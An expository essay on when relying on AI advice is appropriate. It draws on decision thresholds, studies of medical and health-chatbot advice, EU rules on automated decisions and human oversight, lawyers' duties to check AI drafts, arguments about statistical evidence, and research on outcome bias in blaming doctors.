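When the threshold is low, it can be sensible to accept advice that is probably wrong. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) demonstrates this with a simulated doctor who judges whether patients have heart disease and then gets advice from an AI. The doctor recognizes the disease in 60% of the younger patients who have it and correctly judges 95% of all other patients. A miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%.

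Wolczynski and colleagues compared two AI advisers. They trained one to make the best decisions it could by itself, and it gave an answer for every patient. They trained the other to improve a particular doctor's decisions, using data on where the doctor goes wrong and how readily he or she accepts advice. It gave no advice when advice was unlikely to help. In training both, the researchers counted a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. The figures per 100 patients below are calculated from the savings they report.

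| | Adviser trained to decide alone | Adviser trained for this doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its disagreements with the doctor in which it was right | 34.0% | 35.1% |
| Misses prevented per 100 patients | about 3 | about 7 |
| False alarms added per 100 patients | about 8 | about 9 |
| Change in the doctor's total errors | +41% | +18% |
| Saving per 100 patients, measured in false alarms | 0.2 | 12.2 |

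Both advisers led the doctor to make more errors, so a researcher who counted only errors would reject both. But the second adviser prevented enough misses to make up for the extra false alarms. When it disagreed with the doctor, it almost always suggested disease, and such a suggestion needs to be right only 25% of the time to be worth following. Among younger patients its disagreements were right 47% of the time, above that threshold, and its advice saved 13.7 per 100 patients in the whole group. Among older patients they were right only 15% of the time, below the threshold, and its advice cost 1.4.

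The first adviser was correct about as often but sometimes suggested that sick patients were healthy. Such advice has to be correct more than 75% of the time. Among older patients with heart disease, only 23% of its disagreements with the doctor were correct, and its advice nearly doubled the number of misses.

More than half of the second adviser's suggestions that the doctor accepted were wrong. This is over-reliance by the per-decision standard, but most of it was appropriate by the policy standard, at least for younger patients. No real doctor took part, so Wolczynski and colleagues assumed that the doctor would be 1.5 times as likely as usual to accept a suggestion of disease and half as likely to accept a suggestion of health. A real doctor might start to ignore the AI after finding repeated false alarms.

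### Which error is worse with a health chatbot

Researchers who study health chatbots often worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of a chatbot's answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and asked whether they would follow the advice. When the official guidance was clear, the workers said they would follow 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones.

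Wadhwa and colleagues focus on the acceptance of incorrect advice, which they call a "safety-critical outcome", and report rejections of correct advice only for completeness. They have a good reason for this. A health worker who ignores the chatbot does what she would have done without it, so her patient is no worse off. If she follows wrong advice, she may give worse care than she would have given without the chatbot.

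The reply is that a patient who misses out on good care is harmed whether or not the chatbot caused it. Wadhwa and colleagues themselves list the dangers of delaying a newborn's checkup and of missing a referral for pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. A worker who rejects correct advice can miss that referral. Correct advice is also usually more common than wrong advice outside an experiment. If a chatbot were right 90% of the time and workers responded at the rates above, they would reject about 138 correct answers in every 1,000 and follow about 59 wrong ones. Following a wrong answer would have to be about 2.3 times as harmful, on average, as rejecting a correct one for the two errors to do equal harm overall.

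The choice of costs can also change which chatbot design is best. Wadhwa and colleagues presented the same health information in several styles, including a neutral style, a story about a fellow health worker, and the official voice of the health department. When the guidance was clear, though, the official style was best whatever the two kinds of error cost, because it had the lowest rate of both. Workers rejected only 9.5% of its right answers and followed only 9.1% of its wrong ones.

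The neutral style and the fellow worker's story are harder to compare. When the situation was ambiguous, workers given the story style followed 93.8% of the chatbot's right answers and 100% of its wrong ones, while those given the neutral style followed 85.7% and 53.3%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the story style does less harm once the chatbot is right more than about 85% of the time. If following wrong advice is three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, that threshold rises to about 95%. These thresholds are only illustrations, because each rate comes from a few answers and the difference in rejections of right advice could easily be due to chance.

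Wadhwa and colleagues' main score, calibrated trust, is the share of correct advice that workers follow minus the share of wrong advice that they follow. It gives equal weight to rejecting correct advice and following wrong advice, even though the researchers consider one of these errors more dangerous. Two styles could therefore get the same score even if one led to much more harm.

### When to accept advice without checking it

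People can often check an answer instead of simply accepting or overriding it. Suppose that in the disease example a further test always gives the right result and costs 0.3, on the same scale as before. There are now three choices:

- Acting as if the patient is healthy costs 9p, and is best when the chance of disease is below 3.3%.
- Acting as if the patient has the disease costs 1 − p, and is best when the chance is above 70%.
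- Testing costs 0.3, and is best in between.

When the chance of disease is 12%, testing has a much lower expected loss than accepting the AI's "no disease" advice (1.08) or overriding it (0.88). When the chance is 2%, accepting the advice without a test is the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.18. One in 50 of these patients then goes home with the disease, and by the per-decision standard the doctor over-relied on the AI in that case.

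Most checks can miss errors and take effort as well. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The worker's stake is the gain from success plus the loss from failure. Checking is worth the effort when

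chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × (stake × worker's own chance of success − effort of redoing the task) > effort of checking

If no amount of checking meets this condition, the worker should either do the task or accept the AI's answer unchecked. Ignoring the small cost of running the AI, accepting it unchecked is better when

effort saved > stake × (worker's own chance of success − AI's chance of success)

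In the paper's main illustration, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and the worker's stake is 14. Suppose doing the task takes 2 units of effort. Accepting the AI's answer unchecked loses the worker 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 in expected success but saves 2 units of effort, leaving them 0.6 better off. With the paper's settings, checking isn't worthwhile for a worker who would catch less than about a quarter of the AI's errors even by checking as hard as possible. Such a worker does best to accept everything unchecked from an AI that is less accurate than they are, and can do so without being lazy or mistaken about the AI.

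A better AI can make the results worse. If the same poor checker needed only 1 unit of effort to do the task, they would do it themselves when the AI was 65% accurate, and be right 75% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rose to 70%, accepting its answers would lose only 0.7 in success and save 1 unit of effort. The worker would then accept every answer unchecked, and their accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%.

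Huang and colleagues also illustrate their model with data from a doctor who read 38 cases with and without an AI. The doctor matched the experts' findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. With the AI, the doctor took about a third less time per case. The drop in accuracy is only two cases, so it may be due to chance. If the drop were real, judging whether the doctor relied on the AI appropriately would require deciding how much accuracy the saved time was worth.

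### Regret as a measure

Regret is the expected value, after subtracting the effort of checking, that a person loses by not making the best available choice. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) compares regret with over-reliance, RAIR and RSR. It simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose to answer a question alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. A right answer is worth 1, a partly right answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, minus the effort involved.

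Biswas first shows that people can have zero regret and still over-rely by the per-decision standard. Suppose an AI's answer is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and that accepting it unchecked is the best choice. Someone who does so has zero regret, but a score that counts each accepted wrong answer as 1 and each partly right one as 0.5 gives them an average over-reliance of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. They could avoid this over-reliance only by making a worse choice, such as spending more time on checking than it is worth.

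In the model, checking is better than accepting unchecked if the errors it fixes are worth more than the effort. Suppose that in this example a check improves half of the partly right answers to fully right and detects 60% of the wrong ones, after which the person has a 70% chance of finding the right answer. Checking then adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.067 to the average score. If the effort outweighs about 7% of the value of a right answer, the person should accept the answer unchecked.

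The measures also rank situations differently in the simulation:

| | Over-reliance | RAIR | RSR | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Over-reliance is highest when people do hard tasks with the poor AI, but regret is highest when they do them with the good AI. Biswas explains that people lose less by accepting the poor AI's answers because they would also have done badly alone. With the good AI, they almost never kept their own answer when it was better.

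Biswas didn't fit the simulation to human data, so the results don't show how real people behave, but they do raise a doubt about whether making checks easier would help. When the simulated people could see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this made them more willing to do the same, only 4% of choices involved a check. Reducing the effort of checking by three quarters raised this to 12% but didn't reduce regret. Regret did fall, from 0.22 to 0.07, when people could also see their colleagues checking and were strongly influenced by it.

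### Who decides what an error costs

The policy standard can't be applied until someone decides how bad each kind of error is and how much checking time matters, and the people involved may decide differently. Suppose a patient, a clinic and a doctor consider the same AI answer of "no disease", with a 12% chance that the disease is present.

| Whose costs | Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold | Best response to "no disease" |
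|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 9 | 10% | Override |
| A clinic that pays for follow-up tests | 4 | 20% | Accept |
| A doctor who also fears a lawsuit | 19 | 5% | Override |

A doctor who overrides the AI is relying on it appropriately if we count the patient's costs, but under-relying on it if we count the clinic's. The doctor and the patient agree here, but they would disagree if the chance of disease were 7%. The doctor would then override the AI to avoid a lawsuit, and the patient would undergo tests that they might not have chosen.

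Counting errors doesn't avoid this question, because a count gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. Experimenters often set the weights without discussing them. In the hotel review experiment, for example, participants earned the same 12 cents for spotting a fake review as for recognizing a genuine one. Wolczynski and colleagues let whoever sets up their AI adviser choose the weights and also set a penalty for the time an expert spends on each disagreement. An expert who sees only the adviser's answer may not know whether "disease" means that the patient probably has it or only that the risk is high enough to act on.

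Huang and colleagues give the worker and the employer different costs. In their illustration, the employer's stake in each task is 26 against the worker's 14, and the employer bears only 30% of the worker's effort. The worker who gains 0.6 by accepting the AI's answer unchecked leaves the employer worse off by 26 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.0. This reliance is appropriate by the worker's costs but is over-reliance by the employer's. The model does not separately represent the customer or patient who suffers from a wrong answer. That person might give the worker's effort no weight, unless the time saved went to someone else who needed it.

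An employer can bring a worker's choice closer to the one it prefers by paying for success, or for checking if it can observe it. Huang and colleagues find that when checking is rewarded, more workers check and AI reduces the quality of their work less often. But these payments steer the worker towards the employer's interests, which may differ from the patient's. A clinic that thinks follow-up tests are too expensive could pay its doctors to accept more of the AI's negative results.

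Patients can have more of a say if the AI reports a probability instead of a verdict. A doctor who sees "12% chance of disease" can ask the patient how they feel about further tests, and two patients with the same scan may reasonably choose differently. The doctor would then accept the AI's implied "no" for one patient and override it for the other. Similarly, researchers can report misses and false alarms separately so that readers can decide how much weight to give each. Team accuracy, RAIR and RSR all combine the two kinds of error.

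## Duties to judge each case on its own

A bank that chooses the rule with the lowest expected cost may still have duties to the applicants it turns down. An applicant who asks why she didn't get a loan learns little about her own application if the clerk replies that the AI is right in nine cases out of ten. Bank clerks, doctors, judges and lawyers are often accountable decision-makers, who must answer for a particular decision to the person it affects, or to a court or professional body. They usually owe that person attention to the facts of the case and reasons that he or she can dispute. They also need the power to depart from the advice, since otherwise neither the facts nor the person's objections could change the decision.

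### Being right, looking and explaining

Judging a case on its own can involve three separate duties:

- The duty to be right means giving the correct answer in this case.
- The duty to look means examining the facts of this case before deciding, and overriding the advice if the facts call for it.
- The duty to be able to explain means being able to give the affected person the real reasons for the decision, in a form that he or she can dispute.

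Nobody can meet a duty to be right every time. Even a clerk who picked the right side of every disagreement would give 30 wrong answers in the 1,000 cases. It is fairer to expect the clerk to give each applicant the best available chance of a right answer, which is the policy standard. A clerk who can't tell which advice is wrong meets that standard by always accepting the advice.

A clerk who accepts all 1,000 of the AI's answers without opening the files breaks the duty to look 1,000 times, including in the 900 cases where the answer is right. A second clerk could also accept every answer, but only after reading each file, phoning applicants when something is unclear, and finding nothing that outweighs the AI's record. The second clerk has met the duty, though both get the same scores for reliance.

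In 660 of the 1,000 cases, the clerk who reads the files independently reaches the same answer as the AI. The clerk can then justify the decision with facts from the file, such as two missed payments, and the applicant can try to show that she made those payments. In the other 340 cases, the clerk reached the opposite answer but deferred to the AI. The only reason the clerk can honestly give for those decisions is that the AI is usually right when the two disagree, which the applicant can hardly dispute.

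| Clerk | Right answers | Looks at the case | Can give reasons from the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything without opening the files | 900 | Never | Never |
| Reads every file, then accepts everything | 900 | Always | In 660 cases |
| Ignores the AI and decides from the file | 700 | Always | In all 1,000 cases, though the reasons mislead in 300 |

A clerk who always accepts the AI's advice therefore breaks the duty to look only if the clerk skips the files, but breaks the duty to be able to explain whenever the clerk would have decided differently. An AI that gives its own reasons can help the clerk partly meet the duty to explain, if the clerk can check those reasons against the file. A clerk who accepts the AI's answer first and then searches the file for something to cite still doesn't meet it, because the clerk would refuse the applicant even if she disproved the cited fact.

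An applicant who cared only about getting a correct decision would prefer either of the first two clerks to the last. So the duties to look and to explain need either another justification or evidence that they make decisions more accurate.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person keeps at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own point of view and to contest the decision. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision.

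Article 22 sets no level of accuracy above which an organization may skip these steps, although the preamble calls for sound statistical methods and a low risk of error. A bank whose software is right 99% of the time has the same obligations as one whose software is right 70% of the time, so the article protects something other than average accuracy.

A bank might try to avoid these obligations by having a person formally make each decision after seeing the software's output. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. According to its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and predicting that they will behave as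 the group has. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it reached the score, and the lender generally wouldn't know. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that whether a score counts as a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions applied, and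 that the court relied on the German court's description to settle the point.

"Almost all cases" is a kind of reliance rate, counted only among people with low scores, so whether Article 22 protected OQ depended on how lenders treated many other applicants. The court did not say how high the rate must be, and a lender can lower it without looking at anybody's file. Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants with low scores would repay. If the lender gives loans to 20 of the 100 at random, its refusal rate falls from 100% to 80%, and about 14 people who would repay get loans by luck. The other 56 who would repay are still refused, and nobody has considered anything about them except their score.

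A high rate doesn't prove that nobody looked, either, as the clerk who reads every file shows. The rate is a useful warning sign, but to find out whether people looked, an investigator would need to know what they read, how long they took and whether anything in a file could have changed their minds. The CJEU also ruled on a score from an outside agency, so its judgment doesn't directly decide the case of a clerk who approves forecasts from the bank's own software, though that case raises a similar worry.

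### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard or override its output "in any particular situation".

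Article 14 gives overseers the power to override the system in single cases but does not oblige them to use it. An overseer who accepts every answer does not violate its text, provided they understand the system and could have decided otherwise. The article also sets no standard for how good the overseer must be at spotting errors. It requires some of the conditions overseers need to check answers, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

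The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in camera footage. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

How much a second check helps depends on what the checkers can see. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right, and a checker confirms 850 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. If a second checker is equally good and makes independent mistakes, both will confirm about 803 right matches and 25 wrong ones. The second check halves the number of wrong matches but loses 47 more right ones, which is worthwhile if acting on a wrong match is more than about 1.9 times as bad as missing a right one. If both people confirm everything, or miss the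 same errors, the second check adds nothing.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending law took effect six days earlier. Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 starts to apply on December 2, 2027. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, says this date is for stand-alone high-risk systems. The date for high-risk systems embedded in products is August 2, 2028.

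### Lawyers who sign what an AI has drafted

Lawyers already have a duty to check documents they draft with AI. Judges have dealt with more than 1,500 cases involving material made up by AI, such as nonexistent precedents. *From Process to Evidence*, the paper on lawyers' use of AI, describes how New York's legal profession has responded. In March 2026 the state's courts adopted a model rule that individual judges may apply. Under the rule, anyone who files a document drafted with AI must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. Their signature certifies that they did so, and the judge can penalize them if they didn't.

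A 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion is more flexible than the New York rule, which requires a review of every filing, whatever the tool's record. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if earlier tests provide a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is close to the policy standard, because a good record can justify accepting some output with little checking.

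The paper defines appropriate reliance output by output, and this definition serves a different purpose from the two rates that measure it. A lawyer can use rates to learn where a tool tends to fail and how much checking it needs, but not to determine whether a particular brief is sound. The paper also argues that a generated document is a single piece of writing rather than a sample to generalize from.

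Courts do accept overall statistics for some legal work. In document review, software searches a fixed collection of files for those relevant to a lawsuit, and for more than a decade courts have accepted figures on the share it finds. Missing 5% of the relevant files is different in kind from fabricating one citation in a brief, because the search is meant to find a large enough share of the files, while a lawyer who cites a source is telling the judge that it exists.

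Small error rates also matter because a brief contains many citations. Suppose an AI invents one citation in 100 and its errors are independent. A brief with 30 citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented citation. If the lawyer's check catches nine out of ten inventions, the chance falls to about 3%. Looking up a citation is quick and filing a false one can have serious consequences, so someone who applied the policy standard would also tell the lawyer to check.

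The two standards are more likely to conflict when the AI has left something out. A lawyer can find an invented case by reviewing the text, but can find a relevant case that the AI omitted only by redoing the research. The paper lists several options, including turning the task down, doing without the tool, using it only for the parts that the lawyer can check, and redoing all the work. The lawyer can also check some of the output, accept the remaining risk, and sign. Lawyers who choose this last option will sometimes file a document with a serious gap. Whether their reliance was appropriate by the policy standard depends on how likely such gaps are, and the paper finds that nobody has the evidence to say.

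By signing a filing, a lawyer takes responsibility for its contents but does not claim that relying on AI was appropriate. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a firm had a written policy that required lawyers to verify AI output independently, and one of its lawyers filed fabricated material anyway. The policy didn't specify how much verification that tool and task needed.

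### The claim to be judged as an individual

The philosophical argument for judging each person separately draws on a debate about whether a court may hold someone liable on statistics alone. Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses a well-known example in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986). A taxi drives a woman off the road at night, and she can't tell which company it belongs to. Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis in town and Green Cab runs the rest. In a civil case she only has to show that Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, and its share of the taxis makes the probability 60%. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay on this evidence. They object much less if a witness who is right 60% of the time testifies that the taxi was red.

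Thomson's explanation is that the witness's testimony is causally connected to the accident. If the witness is right, she said "red" because the taxi was red. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis would have been the same whoever caused the accident. If a court makes Red Cab pay based on that share, and Red Cab did cause the accident, the court is right only by luck.

The example has the same structure as always accepting advice. Over 100 such accidents, a court that always holds Red Cab liable is right about 60 times, and one that always clears it is right about 40 times. The more accurate policy makes Red Cab pay for the 40 accidents that Green Cab caused, while Green Cab never pays. Red Cab can reasonably object to this even if it accepts that no other policy would produce fewer mistakes.

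David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They agree that a witness's testimony tends to vary with the truth, while market shares don't, but they doubt that courts should give up accuracy just to have evidence that does. They value such evidence for its effect on behavior, because people have less reason to obey the law if the evidence against them will be the same either way. In the taxi case, the market shares would be the same however recklessly Green Cab's drivers drove. In lending, an applicant can improve her chances by paying her bills if the bank judges her on missed payments, but not if it judges her on her neighborhood.

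Other writers doubt that there is a clear line between judging individuals and judging by statistics. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer argues that all evidence rests on generalizations, since we believe a witness only because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available about them, statistical or not. This requirement comes close to the policy standard, applied to one person at a time. Under it, a clerk who ignores an accurate forecast may also be failing to treat the applicant as an individual.

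The difference between these positions shows up among the 100 low-score applicants, of whom 70 would repay. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4. Lending to everyone would lose the bank 30 × 4 − 70 × 1 = 50, so the best rule based on the score alone is to refuse them all. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 have recently found steady work, which is recorded in their files but not reflected in the score, and that only two of these 40 would default. Lending to them would earn the bank 38 × 1 − 2 × 4 = 30. If the clerk refuses all 100 without opening the files, these 40 have a strong complaint under either standard, and the bank misses out on that profit.

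Of the other 60 applicants, 32 would repay and 28 would default, but nothing in the files distinguishes the two groups. By Lippert-Rasmussen's test, the bank has treated the applicants as individuals once it has read everything it reasonably could. Thomson's test is harder to apply because a future default can't have left any trace, so no evidence about it could have the causal connection she describes. If banks had to meet her test, they couldn't refuse anyone a loan based on a forecast.

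Her argument therefore seems to have much more force when a decision accuses someone of having done something. Suppose an AI flags a woman on welfare benefits as a likely fraudster. If it flags her because many people of her age in her area have committed fraud, she is in Red Cab's position. If it has found payments to her from an employer she didn't declare, the evidence is about what she did. An AI can supply either kind of evidence, and so can a person. A clerk who overrides the AI on a hunch about "people like her" wrongs her in the same way as the profile would, so having a human in the process doesn't by itself satisfy her claim.

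### Reasons about the AI and reasons about the case

A clerk who always accepts the AI's advice can also be lucky that the AI is accurate, if the clerk never found out whether it was. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*), argues that people should rely on AI for objective reasons. He points out that someone can meet the per-decision definition of appropriate reliance by accident, so he adds two requirements to it. Reliance should be efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste time or effort, and calibrated, meaning that it is based on a correct assessment of what the system can do, including how accurate, safe and robust it is.

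His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, but he reads the system's documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special display. His colleagues do equally well with much less effort. Bob may check less as he comes to understand the system, but his hospital still requires certain checks and a written rationale for each treatment. These rules create a record that others can examine later, which Bob's skill alone doesn't.

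Ferrario's calibration requirement distinguishes between two clerks who always accept the AI's advice. One has studied how often the AI is right about applicants like these, and the other assumes the software is good. Both get 900 cases right, but only the first has a reason for accepting the advice and is likely to notice if the AI gets worse. Ferrario acknowledges that calibrated reliance can still go wrong in a single case because AI predictions are probabilistic, so a clerk who meets the requirement may still fail the duty to be right.

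Relying on the AI's record doesn't fully meet the duty to be able to explain a decision either. The record explains why the clerk trusted the AI, but not what in the application led to a refusal, which the applicant needs to know to contest it. She could still object that her case is unlike those in the record. If the 90% figure comes from people with salaries and she is self-employed, it may not apply to her. A clerk with objective reasons for relying on the AI therefore has to look at each file at least closely enough to see whether the AI's record covers it.

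### Review by people who cannot spot the errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and criticizes the idea that human review protects people. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, which fits the experiments in which people rejected good advice and accepted bad. Green argues that the policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human reviewer provides a false sense of security. He adds that they let the agencies and vendors responsible for an algorithm avoid answering for the harm it does.

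Responsibility can shift in the same way in the New York courts. Wherever a judge adopts the model rule, people who represent themselves have the same duty as lawyers to review AI-assisted filings, though they are the least able to recognize a bad argument. A legal aid program that can't afford research staff is supposed to find out its AI tool's error rates itself. *From Process to Evidence* calls this a misallocation, because the rules give the job of evaluating AI to those least equipped to do it.

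In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) warns that review in American government agencies can become "procedural theater". He reports from his own research that people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If he is right, an agency can't assume that reviewers who caught errors in their first month will still catch them a year later, especially if it also expects them to work faster.

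One reply to Green is that a reviewer can do more than search for errors in the AI's answer. Article 22 lets affected people give their own point of view, and they may know things that the clerk doesn't and that are missing from the AI's data. OQ, for example, believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. Suppose a bank's AI refuses 300 applicants, 40 of them because their records include someone else's debt. A clerk who reviews all 300 refusals using the same records won't find any of the 40. If the bank instead shows each applicant the facts behind the refusal, those 40 can see that the debt isn't theirs. If 30 of them object, along with 60 applicants whose records are correct, the clerk has 90 files to investigate. A third of those files contain a mistake, compared with 13% of all refusals.

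This makes the duty to explain useful for accuracy as well as fairness. The clerk only needs to be able to check a disputed fact, and needs no special talent for judging when the AI is wrong. The method works less well when the affected person knows no more than the AI does, as with a patient and an X-ray. It also leaves out people who don't object, perhaps because they lack time or confidence, or don't understand the letter. In the example, ten of the 40 lose their loans because of someone else's debt and never find out that they could have done something about it.

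Another reply is that somebody has to answer for a decision, or nobody will have a reason to check it. A lawyer who may be penalized for citing a fabricated case has a strong incentive to look it up in a database. But a penalty works only if the person who answers for the error could have prevented it. A bank clerk can't detect a flaw in a credit model from one applicant's file, and a penalty would only encourage the clerk to override more advice, both good and bad. For such errors, it makes more sense to hold the bank or the vendor responsible.

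People may deserve a human hearing even if it never changes the result, since many would rather hear a refusal from someone who has read their file. But if the clerk can't or never would depart from the AI's answer, the applicant gets only the appearance of attention, and she may give up a better remedy because she believes someone has considered her case.

Green would keep human oversight where it works. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and have evidence that any human oversight it plans will be effective. The public would then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after using it for a while.

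A bank could run such a test by mixing applications with known answers into its clerks' ordinary work. If the clerks override the AI's planted errors no more often than they override its right answers, their approval doesn't protect applicants from those errors. The bank could then admit that the AI makes the decisions. It would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as the applicant's explicit consent, and a refused applicant would still have the right to present her side to a person with the power to change the result.

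## How people assign blame after a wrong decision

A doctor or bank clerk usually has to answer for a decision only after it has gone wrong, when everyone involved knows the right answer. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge the quality of a choice by how it turned out, even though they know everything the decision-maker knew. Someone who judges reliance on an AI this way in effect applies the per-decision standard.

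### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the bias. The researchers questioned eight of the students afterwards. Seven said outcomes should not count, but they showed the bias too.

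In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of winning $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Something similar can happen when a doctor overrides an AI that turns out to be right, because there is a record of the better answer the doctor rejected.

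Outcome bias can lead people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In some versions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the other. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet when the classmate drew red, switched and drew red again, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate drew black, switched and drew black again, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

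*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said they should not, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). This suggests that outcome bias would be hard to correct in a courtroom, since many jurors may not accept that they should ignore the outcome.

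### Doctors who accept or override AI advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested legal scholars' worry that doctors might avoid following an AI that recommends unusual treatment, because negligence law favors usual practice. In March 2020, they showed American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI that her hospital routinely uses recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepts or overrides the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with lower ratings meaning more blame. The researchers analyzed responses from 1,356 people.

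Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas in the United States a lay jury usually decides.

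| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Unusual dose, as the AI advised | Unusual dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

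Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, which must be a misprint on a seven-point scale.

In the 2020 study, going against the AI lowered a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the unusual dose lowered it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had advised. Overriding unusual advice therefore did not protect doctors from blame.

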